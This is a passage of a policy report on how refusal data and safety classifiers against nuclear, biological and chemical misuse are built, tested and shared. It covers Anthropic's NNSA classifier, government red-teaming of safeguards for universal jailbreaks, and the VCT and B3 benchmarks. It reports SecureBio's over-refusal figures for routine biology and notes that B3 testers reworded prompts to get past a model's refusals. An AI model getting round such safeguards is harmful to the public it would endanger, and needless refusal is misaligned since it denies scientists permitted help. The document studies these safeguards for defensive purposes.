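The 96.2% figure is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored about 73% on this test. On ordinary traffic, where almost nobody asks about building a nuclear weapon, a classifier that flagged nothing would score well over 99%. The detection rate and the false positive rate are more informative because neither changes just because harmful prompts become more or less common.

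### What a small synthetic test can miss

Eighty-five harmless prompts are too few to show that false positives are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, a test of that size would still produce no false positives about 43% of the time.

On live traffic, where harmful conversations are rare, a false positive rate of 1% would make most flags wrong. Suppose Claude's users have a million conversations on nuclear subjects, of which 100 are harmful. At the detection rate in the test, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. These numbers are invented, but any search for something very rare has the same problem.

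The detection rate is also uncertain. With about 230 harmful prompts, chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 91% to 97%, and that range applies to real attackers only if they write like the people or models who wrote the test. Someone seeking help with a weapon may spread the request over several conversations or disguise it. Anthropic has not said whether its prompts imitated such behaviour, or whether the final figures came from new prompts not used to refine the classifier.

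A more basic problem is that NNSA supplied the indicators, provided the test examples and checked the labels. The test therefore measured how well the classifier had learned NNSA's idea of a worrying conversation. If its indicators left out a route to a weapon, the test prompts probably did too, and the classifier could miss every question about that route and still score 94.8%. Independent weapons specialists could look for such gaps, but they would need the right clearances.

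Anthropic acknowledged that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than its test data. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. The company found these mistakes with hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. This is a sensible way to handle false positives, but it doesn't find conversations that the classifier failed to flag.

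As evidence that the classifier worked, Anthropic reported that the tool had caught prompts from its own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a fairer test than one the participants know about, but the red-teamers were deliberately writing concerning prompts, which are presumably among the easier ones to catch. Anthropic did not say how many prompts they wrote or how many got through. It also did not publish how many prompts the classifier flagged in live traffic or estimate how many it missed.

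### Whether other developers received it

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it said it would share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum. Neither organisation appears to have publicly confirmed that this happened, and no other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or has built a similar one with NNSA.

Anthropic most likely meant the method. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* calls the project a blueprint that any developer could use "in partnership with NNSA", which suggests that each company would get its indicators from the agency. The list was also NNSA's work, so Anthropic may not have been free to pass it on. But in its longer account, Anthropic said it was "making these resources available" to other leading developers, without specifying the resources. A spokesperson also told FedScoop that other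 companies could easily implement the tool.

"Easily" seems optimistic if a second company starts with only the method. It would need a relationship with NNSA, staff who could receive the list of indicators, and time from the agency to check its results. Sharing the list would save much more work than sharing the method. The indicators describe what users say, so most of them should apply to any company's model, and NNSA could write them once for the whole industry.

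The Forum's public work on nuclear risks has focused instead on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian facilities, which AI and nuclear specialists discussed at its workshops in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), published in January, explains that this focus avoids the need for highly classified information, which makes weapons development hard to study. It mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's account, but does not report that the Forum has received the method or that a member has adopted it. The Forum also wants tests of nuclear risk that use no classified or sensitive information, and any developer could use those tests without NNSA's help.

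On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The statement did not mention the classifier.

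Anthropic can run the classifier without NNSA, but only the agency can say whether the indicators are still right. The agency also cannot test a new Claude model for leaks if it is not allowed to use the model. Anthropic has since published little about the state of this work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which runs to more than 200 pages, evaluates chemical and biological weapons risks in detail but has no section on nuclear ones. The most recent figures available to outsiders are therefore from the original test, although the models are now far more capable.

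### The charge of security theatre

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon "security theater" and a magic trick. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. The institute summarises the objection as being that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

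In its published case for the work, Anthropic argues that reactors and weapons rely on the same physics, and that as models improve, developers need to keep checking whether the models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. A model could in principle work out something that no single document in its training data contains. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar danger, that a model might combine scattered public facts to find a weakness in a nuclear facility.

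This partly answers the objection. A model can be dangerous without having read a secret if it can reconstruct one, and Anthropic reported better novel mathematical and scientific reasoning in its September models. But experts who used Mythos 5.1 to plan biological and chemical attacks found that it rarely produced novel ideas. Nobody outside the project can say which finding applies better to nuclear weapons. NNSA knows what Claude revealed in the top-secret tests, and it would do much to settle the dispute by stating whether any of that went beyond the open literature. If some of it did, even saying so might be too sensitive to publish.

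Khlaaf's argument also works better against a filter on answers than against a monitor. A bank may want to know that a customer has asked how to launder money even if its staff couldn't explain how. Likewise, Anthropic has reason to notice a user who persistently seeks weapons designs, whatever Claude can tell them. The objection still applies to how Anthropic presented the tool. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines "safeguards" in nuclear policy as measures to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting the misuse of material or technology early. A classifier on one company's chatbot is much more limited, and someone who reads only the phrase "nuclear safeguards" could easily overestimate it.

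### What carries over to biology and chemistry

When Anthropic wanted to know which nuclear questions were dangerous, NNSA was the clear agency to ask, because it is officially responsible for nuclear weapons information and had the authority to decide what it could reveal. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons has its own legal category, "Restricted Data", and can be secret from the moment someone produces it. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services.

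Biology has no equivalent. Governments classify some defence research and regulate who may possess certain pathogens and chemicals, but most of the relevant knowledge is in journals and textbooks or is known to scientists who have never held a security clearance. Health, agriculture, defence and security agencies share responsibility, and none of them could issue a list of indicators with NNSA's authority. Anthropic instead gets its biological tests from several sources. It developed its long virology tasks with SecureBio and two contractors, Deloitte and Signature Science.

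Openness in biology also makes a classifier more necessary. Khlaaf's objection is much weaker for biology, because a model's training data probably includes much of the literature that an attacker would want. Physical barriers may also help less. The Frontier Model Forum considers access to high-quality nuclear material a bigger obstacle for an attacker than knowledge, and says that nuclear facilities have physical protections and mature security systems that biosecurity lacks.

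Harmful and harmless questions are probably harder to tell apart in biology than in nuclear science. Few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to design a warhead, but much of virology is dual-use. A short list of indicators might work well for separating weapons design from reactor coursework, but a similar list for virology could flag a large share of virologists. Anthropic has already loosened its biology blocks once to reduce false alarms.

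The exchange of synthetic prompts and corrections is the part of the method most likely to transfer to biology and chemistry. A defence laboratory with classified knowledge of chemical agents could supply warning signs, let a developer write test conversations, and correct the labels without explaining every correction. This secrecy is unnecessary for the much larger body of open knowledge. Independent virologists and chemists can write indicators, see one another's reasons and argue about borderline cases, which nobody without access to NNSA's classified information can do for the nuclear list. They may still keep the resulting prompts private, but they can choose to share them with academics and foreign developers, who could not expect to receive a list from a nuclear weapons agency.

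## What government AI institutes receive from developers and give back

No agency has the authority over biology or chemistry that NNSA has in the nuclear field, so developers bring their safeguards in those two fields to general testing bodies. The two main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Developers have given these institutes unfiltered models, unreleased safety classifiers and lists of forbidden requests. The institutes mostly send back reports of weaknesses, and each report seems to go only to the developer whose model they tested.

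### Who has signed

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The memorandums of understanding gave the institute access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX's xAI. By then it had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports.

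These five companies overlap only partly with the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta are members but appear in neither of CAISI's announcements, while xAI has an agreement with CAISI but is not a Forum member. If CAISI found a gap in one of xAI's filters, the Forum's members would have no obvious way to hear about it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, outlined the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Testers from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, like the one NNSA used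 for Claude.

Microsoft signed with UK AISI at the same time. UK AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is older and better documented. Neither institute can compel a developer to take part.

### What developers hand over

Anthropic and OpenAI published the fullest accounts of their work with the institutes on 12 September 2025. Anthropic's covers its safety classifiers in general, while OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) has a section on biological misuse.

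| Material | Anthropic, to CAISI and UK AISI | OpenAI, to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Versions ranging from no safeguards to full safeguards | Variants with some guardrails removed |
| Filters | Early classifiers, before launch | Unreleased prototypes of its safeguards |
| Rules | Specific prohibited requests, with criteria for judging answers | Internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse |
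| Signals during a test | Classifier scores | The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations |
| Extra help | Known vulnerabilities and internal safeguard reports | Some protections and account bans switched off |

Anthropic's list of prohibited requests is the clearest documented case of a developer giving refusal data to a government. Anthropic shared it so that testers could concentrate on the areas that mattered most. The company has not disclosed how many requests the list contained or how many concerned biology or chemistry.

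Testers with access to an unfiltered model can see what it would have answered, so they can tell whether a filter blocked something dangerous or harmless.

### What comes back

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its team of AI security and biosecurity specialists looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of hazardous requests. When the team found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and the team tried again. The team met with OpenAI about once a week.

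The institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI addressed some of the problems by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and others by training its classifiers further. It also tested its monitoring system on a set of the institute's jailbreaks.

Government AI institutes gave Anthropic reports on the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both before and after release. One finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have fixed only one example of a wider problem. The institutes also questioned how much evidence Anthropic needed for its claims about risk and how it would monitor a model after release.

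According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the intensive testing, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated methods and triggered so many alerts that a real attacker would probably have lost the account. The testers also had help that no attacker would get, and some of the flaws they found would have been very hard to discover without it.

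This is decent evidence that the testing improved the safeguards, but it comes almost entirely from the companies. The UK AI Security Institute and NIST (2025) confirmed the joint work in short notices that referred readers to the companies' posts. Neither company published refusal rates from before and after the changes or reported whether the stronger filters blocked more legitimate biologists.

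UK AISI has seen both companies' rules and tested both companies' filters, so it is unusually well placed to notice when one company's model refuses a request that the other's answers. Neither company mentions receiving a lesson the institute learned from the other. There may be good reasons for this, since a developer will share less if it expects its rivals to hear about its weaknesses. But an institute could give a general warning about a neglected topic without identifying the company or the method.

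Microsoft's agreement with CAISI may produce material that is easier to share. The two will develop "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows" for testing how models behave under attack, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Microsoft has not said whether the datasets will cover biology or whether other developers will get them. Its agreement with UK AISI includes research on measuring how well safeguards work.

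### The forum that biosecurity experts wanted

In October 2024 the US institute asked the public how to make chemical and biological AI models safer. It was asking mainly about specialised models, such as those that design proteins, rather than chatbots. Two of the replies, both sent on 3 December, came from a biosecurity centre and an industry body, which had different views on sharing.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) called on the institute to set up a public-private forum where government, industry and biosecurity experts could exchange information. It also called for the government or a third party to supply a standard suite of tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers would not each have to invent their own tests, and their results would be easier to compare. Small developers would have gained the most, since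 they are the least able to pay specialists. The Center also wanted secure infrastructure for the tests, to limit the information hazards they would create.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) asked mostly for research, namely more careful accounts of how an attack might happen and tests of what a language model could do when combined with specialised biological tools. On cooperation, the Forum pointed to the AI Safety Fund and its own meetings of companies, academics, civil society groups and government agencies. It proposed that the government institutes help set norms for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests.

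Industry then moved faster than government. Within four months the Forum published its own reporting tiers and announced its members' information-sharing agreement. The US government expanded its testing, but through separate agreements between CAISI and individual companies, and it staffed the TRAINS Taskforce with its own experts. In July 2026 Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wrote in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that established ways for government and industry to share information on biological risks "do not exist". She added that such channels are better developed in cybersecurity.

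The Johns Hopkins Center had also wanted the institute to work with other agencies to keep the most sensitive biological datasets from general release. That too was still a recommendation in the summer of 2026. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reports that the researcher who led a new study at the research organisation RAND favoured tiered access, so that legitimate scientists could still use the data most open to misuse. Such data is used to train biological models and is separate from refusal data, but restricted sharing of either requires deciding who counts as legitimate.

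### Strain on both institutes

CAISI is small for its job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. One director lost the post within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

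CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could tone down findings about bioweapons to please the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more money. Without these reports, academics and smaller developers can no longer learn from the centre's results, and the public has to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

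UK AISI has more money but less assured access to models. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for British tests before its release in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, not to share new models with the British institute before release, and had now dropped the request. The request may explain why Anthropic skipped the tests, but the report, which originated with the Telegraph, did not establish this.

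Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity than the American one. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute "has no teeth" if it relies on companies to volunteer their models. Together, the criticisms suggest that the institute best able to test biological safeguards can do so only while American companies agree, and the US government can discourage them from agreeing.

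### The unpublished American framework

An executive order of June 2026 gave the US government another way to see models early. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a voluntary preview of "covered models" for the government before any other trusted partner gets access. A classified threshold determines which models count. An earlier draft reportedly set a 90-day period, which the administration cut after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An October analysis in Lawfare put the final period at up to 30 days.

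The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. By then, organisations from the left and the right had asked for its release in a joint letter, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

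It is therefore unclear whether the framework covers biology at all. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking ability. If it tests nothing else, biological safeguards still depend on CAISI's separate agreements. Keeping the test questions secret would be easy to defend, for the same reasons that holders of refusal data keep their prompts private. It is much harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing which kinds of risk the government tests for, or what it does with the results.

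The government's treatment of Anthropic in June may also make developers less candid. On 12 June it forced the company to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it allowed them back at the end of the month. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak and disputed the decision. Hersman calls the process a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went. A company thinking of showing the government a flaw in its biology filter now has to consider that the government might take its product off the market. The government can reply that learning about dangerous flaws is of little use if it never acts on them. But clear rules about which flaws justify a withdrawal would make it safer for companies to report the others.

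In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It does not fill the gap, because it deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December, and none involves giving models or test data to the government. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

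### What companies must tell the European Union

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' biological risks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how signatories can comply, and the European Commission also uses it when judging the methods of companies that haven't signed. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their overall safety framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and they must notify it of serious incidents.

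The duty is much firmer than its details. The research organisation GovAI found that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the Office. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, identifies three resulting problems:

- Companies use different methods, baselines and report formats, so the Office cannot easily compare their results.
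- Most evaluations concern the ordinary public version of a model. Companies pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which vetted customers may get a version with fewer restrictions.
- The Office has little view of how companies monitor new biological findings and respond to them, before or after release.

The gap on trusted access matters because companies increasingly separate trusted customers from others, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable. Evaluators who tested Fable's filters would learn little about what a verified organisation could get from Mythos, or what would happen if someone stole that organisation's login.

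GovAI makes nine recommendations. In the one closest to refusal data, it says companies should report how well their safeguards perform against biological misuse and withstand attack. It also recommends that companies report uplift in a standard format and that each level of dangerous capability trigger a response the company has named in advance. Some of this would require new guidance from the Office or a revised Code.

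Standard reports would help the Office compare companies only if the tests behind them were also comparable. A 99% refusal rate on easy prompts may be worse than 90% on prompts that a virologist wrote. The Office would need a common set of difficult prompts, or at least a way to judge how difficult each company's set was. GovAI's main priorities all concern what companies should do and report. They would improve the information the regulator receives but would not give developers better data for training their models.

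### Two designs for a wider channel

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse for reports of dangerous model capabilities. A "finder", such as a developer or an independent researcher, would report a discovery to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", who could prepare countermeasures before the news became public. The idea comes from software security, where researchers often report a flaw privately and allow time for a repair before they publish it.

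Most defenders would be government agencies, organised into working groups by type of risk. AI companies, firms that rent out computing power and other private bodies could also receive reports. An academic could submit a warning about a model, and developers would have to set up procedures for accepting such warnings. However, the clearinghouse would send information mainly to bodies that could act on it, so a university group that wanted data for its own research might get nothing back.

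Many people interviewed for the proposal thought that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. With such vague definitions, companies worried about liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, or hold back reports in case the legal protections did not apply. The proposal also built on mandatory reporting under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so Congress would now have to make reporting compulsory.

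A clearinghouse of this kind would probably end up holding some refusal data, even though it would not set out to collect it. An agency told that a model can help with a dangerous task will want to check, and the simplest way is to ask for the prompts that revealed the capability. The clearinghouse would then have a growing file of hazardous prompts from many developers. The file would be very useful for training other models to refuse, but it would also be a very attractive target for theft.

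Two years later Hersman proposed an AI threat fusion center, an office that would combine information from several organisations, including intelligence about people trying to misuse AI. She argues that what the government knows about how hostile groups seek dangerous capabilities is classified, so AI companies must build defences without it. Companies can learn from cyberattacks because they are common, but biological attacks are so rare that a company may have no real example to learn from until it is too late.

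Hersman wants a partnership between the government and "the nation's frontier AI companies". This would probably exclude academics, small open-weight developers and foreign companies, unless someone passed them an unclassified version. She cites similar calls from three Washington research organisations, one of which wants a federal "fusion point" for information on AI risks.

The fusion center could improve refusal data by sharing what intelligence agencies may know about real groups, including what they have tried to find out and how much they already understood. A virologist who writes test prompts otherwise has to imagine what an attacker would ask. Even a general description would help developers write more realistic prompts. NNSA did something similar with its nuclear warning signs, though it drew on knowledge of weapons rather than attackers. However, companies would need cleared staff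 and secure rooms to receive the most sensitive information, which would further favour the largest firms.

| | Clearinghouse (2024) | Fusion center (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A model's dangerous ability | Attackers' aims and methods |
| Main contributors | Developers and independent researchers | Government agencies and frontier companies |
| Main recipients | Government agencies, with some private bodies | Government and frontier companies |
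| Likely use for refusal data | New topics for models to refuse | More realistic prompts |

### Chemical weapons

Chemistry appears in the titles of these arrangements more often than in their contents. The 2024 consultation covered chemical models, but the Johns Hopkins Center limited its recommendations to biological ones. OpenAI says that CAISI has evaluated its models' "chemical-biological" capabilities, but the joint safeguards work it describes is about biology. Anthropic's list of prohibited requests may well have included chemical ones, though the company has not confirmed this.

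None of the accounts of testing by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and NIST describes a government giving a developer chemical prompts, labels or warning signs. None mentions the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Judging by these accounts, the sharing of chemical refusal data between states and developers is almost undocumented.

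The OPCW could plausibly help with a taxonomy, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already includes public lists of controlled chemicals that nearly every country has accepted. Biology has no international list with the same standing. But a developer could not simply turn the chemical lists into a filter, because the Convention also bans unlisted toxic chemicals if they are intended for use as weapons, and many listed substances have ordinary industrial uses. A filter that matched names would block a factory chemist's question about storing a listed chemical safely and miss a question about an unlisted poison.

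Developers would still need chemists to write the prompts. The OPCW would be an awkward place to store the prompts because almost every government is a member, and some members have accused others of using chemical weapons.

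## The Virology Capabilities Test and the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

A fund backed by AI companies has paid for two sets of specialist biological prompts. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model helps with practical laboratory work on viruses. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) collects questions that someone planning an attack with bacteria might ask. Neither set is available for public download, and neither covers chemical weapons. Both were designed to measure what a model can do, but developers can also use them to find prompts that a model should refuse but doesn't.

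The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 and has raised more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic backers such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced its closure and the Forum took over. By then, SecureBio had finished VCT and the company Nemesys Insights had finished B3. Companies that pay for tests of their own products have an obvious interest in easy ones, but SecureBio published a VCT result that was uncomfortable for the test's funders.

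### From a dangerous answer to a missing refusal

Suppose a developer runs a specialist's questions through its model. The developer wants accurate answers to the harmless questions. A poor answer to a hazardous question means the model can't yet help much on that topic, though its successor might. If the model answers a hazardous question accurately, it should have refused, and the developer can build training examples around that prompt.

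Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop. In each round, the company trained a model, generated prompts meant to make it answer harmfully or refuse needlessly, and added the prompts that worked to the next round's data.

Whether a refusal is desirable depends on the question. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of a test on routine molecular biology and more than 90% of a test on human pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. The first result looks like over-refusal, but the second may be what a cautious developer wants.

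Grading the answers can also expose failed refusals that a simple count of refusals would record as successes. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model sometimes declined a dual-use protein-design task but gave away a correct answer to it by suggesting a safer alternative.

### How virologists wrote and checked VCT

VCT has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks what happened or what to do next. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit, recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of nearly six years. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question double-blind, and SecureBio removed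 any that non-experts could answer with a web search.

VCT was designed to test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists usually pick up from colleagues because nobody has written it down. Largely for that reason, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates VCT as much more informative about real biological risk than older tests such as WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions.

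In the version that Reflection AI used, each question offers a list of statements, and a model scores only if it selects every correct one and no incorrect one. A question with five statements has 31 possible selections, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time. A score of 22% is therefore well above chance.

SecureBio left general laboratory methods out of VCT, along with a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous. Omitting the hazardous part makes a leak less dangerous, but it also makes the set less useful for refusal training, because the questions that a model most needs to refuse are missing. Virologists use all the methods in VCT every day for beneficial research, so a model that refused the whole test would be useless to them. A developer can infer from a high score that its model has expert knowledge of practical virology and needs good refusals there, but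 somebody still has to write the hazardous prompts to train those refusals.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' safety policies, quotes xAI's framework. Under that framework, xAI uses VCT to measure knowledge and has a separate, internal set of "benign and restricted" biology and chemistry queries, which it developed with SecureBio.

### What the scores mean

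| Who took the test | Score | Percentile among the virologists |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on questions in their own specialities | 22.1% (average) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94th |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100th |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | Above every expert |

The last score comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

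These comparisons somewhat favor the models. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have learned the consensus of a whole field, while each virologist worked alone. In a real laboratory, a researcher who is stuck would ask colleagues. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how experts score as a group, which would be a fairer comparison. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and the key may not always be right.

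Good advice also doesn't guarantee good laboratory work, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests.

Expert-written tests become less informative as models improve. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* warns that experts cannot supply reliable answers for testing models that know more than the experts do. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in such tests no longer provide new information, though some difficult ones still distinguish between models. This matters less for testing refusals, because a hazardous question that every model can answer can still be used to check whether a model declines.

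### Who can get VCT

The Frontier Model Forum announced in June 2025 that VCT was available to safety teams, regulatory bodies and academic researchers working on AI and biological safety. It did not say what applicants must show to get access, or whether recipients must promise not to train on the questions. Such a promise matters because training on them could help a company build a better virology assistant.

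TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". This is the clearest public example of a biological test set passing through the Forum, but it is weak evidence that competitors share their own secrets, because the set came from a non-profit and the Forum's founders had helped pay for it.

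Companies outside the Forum also have access to VCT. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on it, and Reflection AI, which releases open-weight models, ran the text-only questions. Forum membership does not seem to be a condition of access, at least for commercial developers.

### The threat chain behind B3

B3 starts from the attacker's plans. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, worked with ten biosecurity experts to divide a bacterial attack into nine categories:

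1. deciding to use a biological weapon
2. choosing a target
3. choosing a bacterium
4. acquiring it, along with equipment and people
5. producing it
6. turning it into a weapon
7. delivering it
8. increasing the attack's effect
9. avoiding detection throughout

The experts broke these down further into 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven specialists and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The team removed duplicates, questions whose answers were easy to look up, and questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

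Several categories involve little biology, so a developer who gets all its prompts from virologists would probably have few about choosing a target or avoiding the police. Non-specialists were included because unskilled attackers are more likely than experts to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. An unskilled attacker's questions can be almost identical to an ordinary student's, which makes them some of the hardest to label.

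Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) turned this structure into prompts in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*. They gathered more than 7,000 candidates from online prompt writing, red-teaming and existing tests, and cut them to 1,010. They kept prompts that ordinary search tools could not easily answer. This filter is sensible for refusal data too, because refusing to give information that is easy to find through a search does not protect anyone.

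All 1,010 B3 prompts are open-ended and come without reference answers. A leak would therefore reveal less than a leak of graded answers, and it would not provide an answer key for training a model. Without a key, experts have to read every response, so a small developer that obtained the prompts might not be able to afford the grading.

### Removing the names

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of B3. The first names specific bacteria and places. The second replaces the name of each bacterium with a placeholder, and the third also replaces the names of cities and states. Whoever runs the test fills in the placeholders.

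The blanks let testers choose which bacteria to ask about. They also make the set safer to share, because a prompt that pairs a technique with a particular bacterium may hint that the two go together. Someone who stole the file with the names left blank would learn the questions but not which bacteria to ask about.

The protection is only partial, because a knowledgeable reader could guess some of the missing names. Recipients also have to restore the names of dangerous agents to get a realistic test. Ackerman and colleagues argue that harmless stand-ins can give misleading results, since a model's training data may include little about laboratory work with a tightly controlled bacterium but a great deal about its history as a weapon. Once the names are restored, the file needs as much protection as the original. If two developers fill in different names, their scores are not comparable.

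Developers could also use the blanks in refusal training. A question about growing a bacterium may be hazardous if it names a recognised weapons agent and harmless if it names one used to make yoghurt. Filling in the blank both ways would give a developer one question the model should refuse and one it should answer, and training on such pairs could teach the model to base its refusals on the organism instead of the wording. A specialist would have to check the pairs, because some questions are hazardous whichever bacterium they name.

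### Release after the hazard review

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said that the B3 prompts, a tool for using them and the accompanying papers would follow, "pending an information hazard review". The three papers were published by the end of the year, with parts missing. Ackerman and colleagues published the details of the first five categories but only the headings of the last four. They also withheld the ordered list of 117 tasks, which they feared could serve as a blueprint for an attack.

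The full outline is available on request to people with "an established track record of AI safety work", and the task list is restricted to "vetted users". Neither the paper on the outline nor the one on the pilot gives separate terms for the 1,010 prompts, explains how the vetting works or names anyone who has received the prompts. Presumably anyone requesting them needs at least the same track record. That condition suits established safety researchers but is awkward for a microbiologist new to AI or a small company preparing its first model, both of which could put the prompts to good use.

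### The pilot

Ackerman and colleagues piloted B3 on an open model that they considered comparable to leading closed ones. They altered the prompts to get around the model's refusals because they wanted as many answers as possible to evaluate. Even so, they expected a safe model to refuse most of the prompts, and this one refused 8.1%. They did not report how often it refused the unaltered prompts, a rate that would better indicate what an ordinary user would see.

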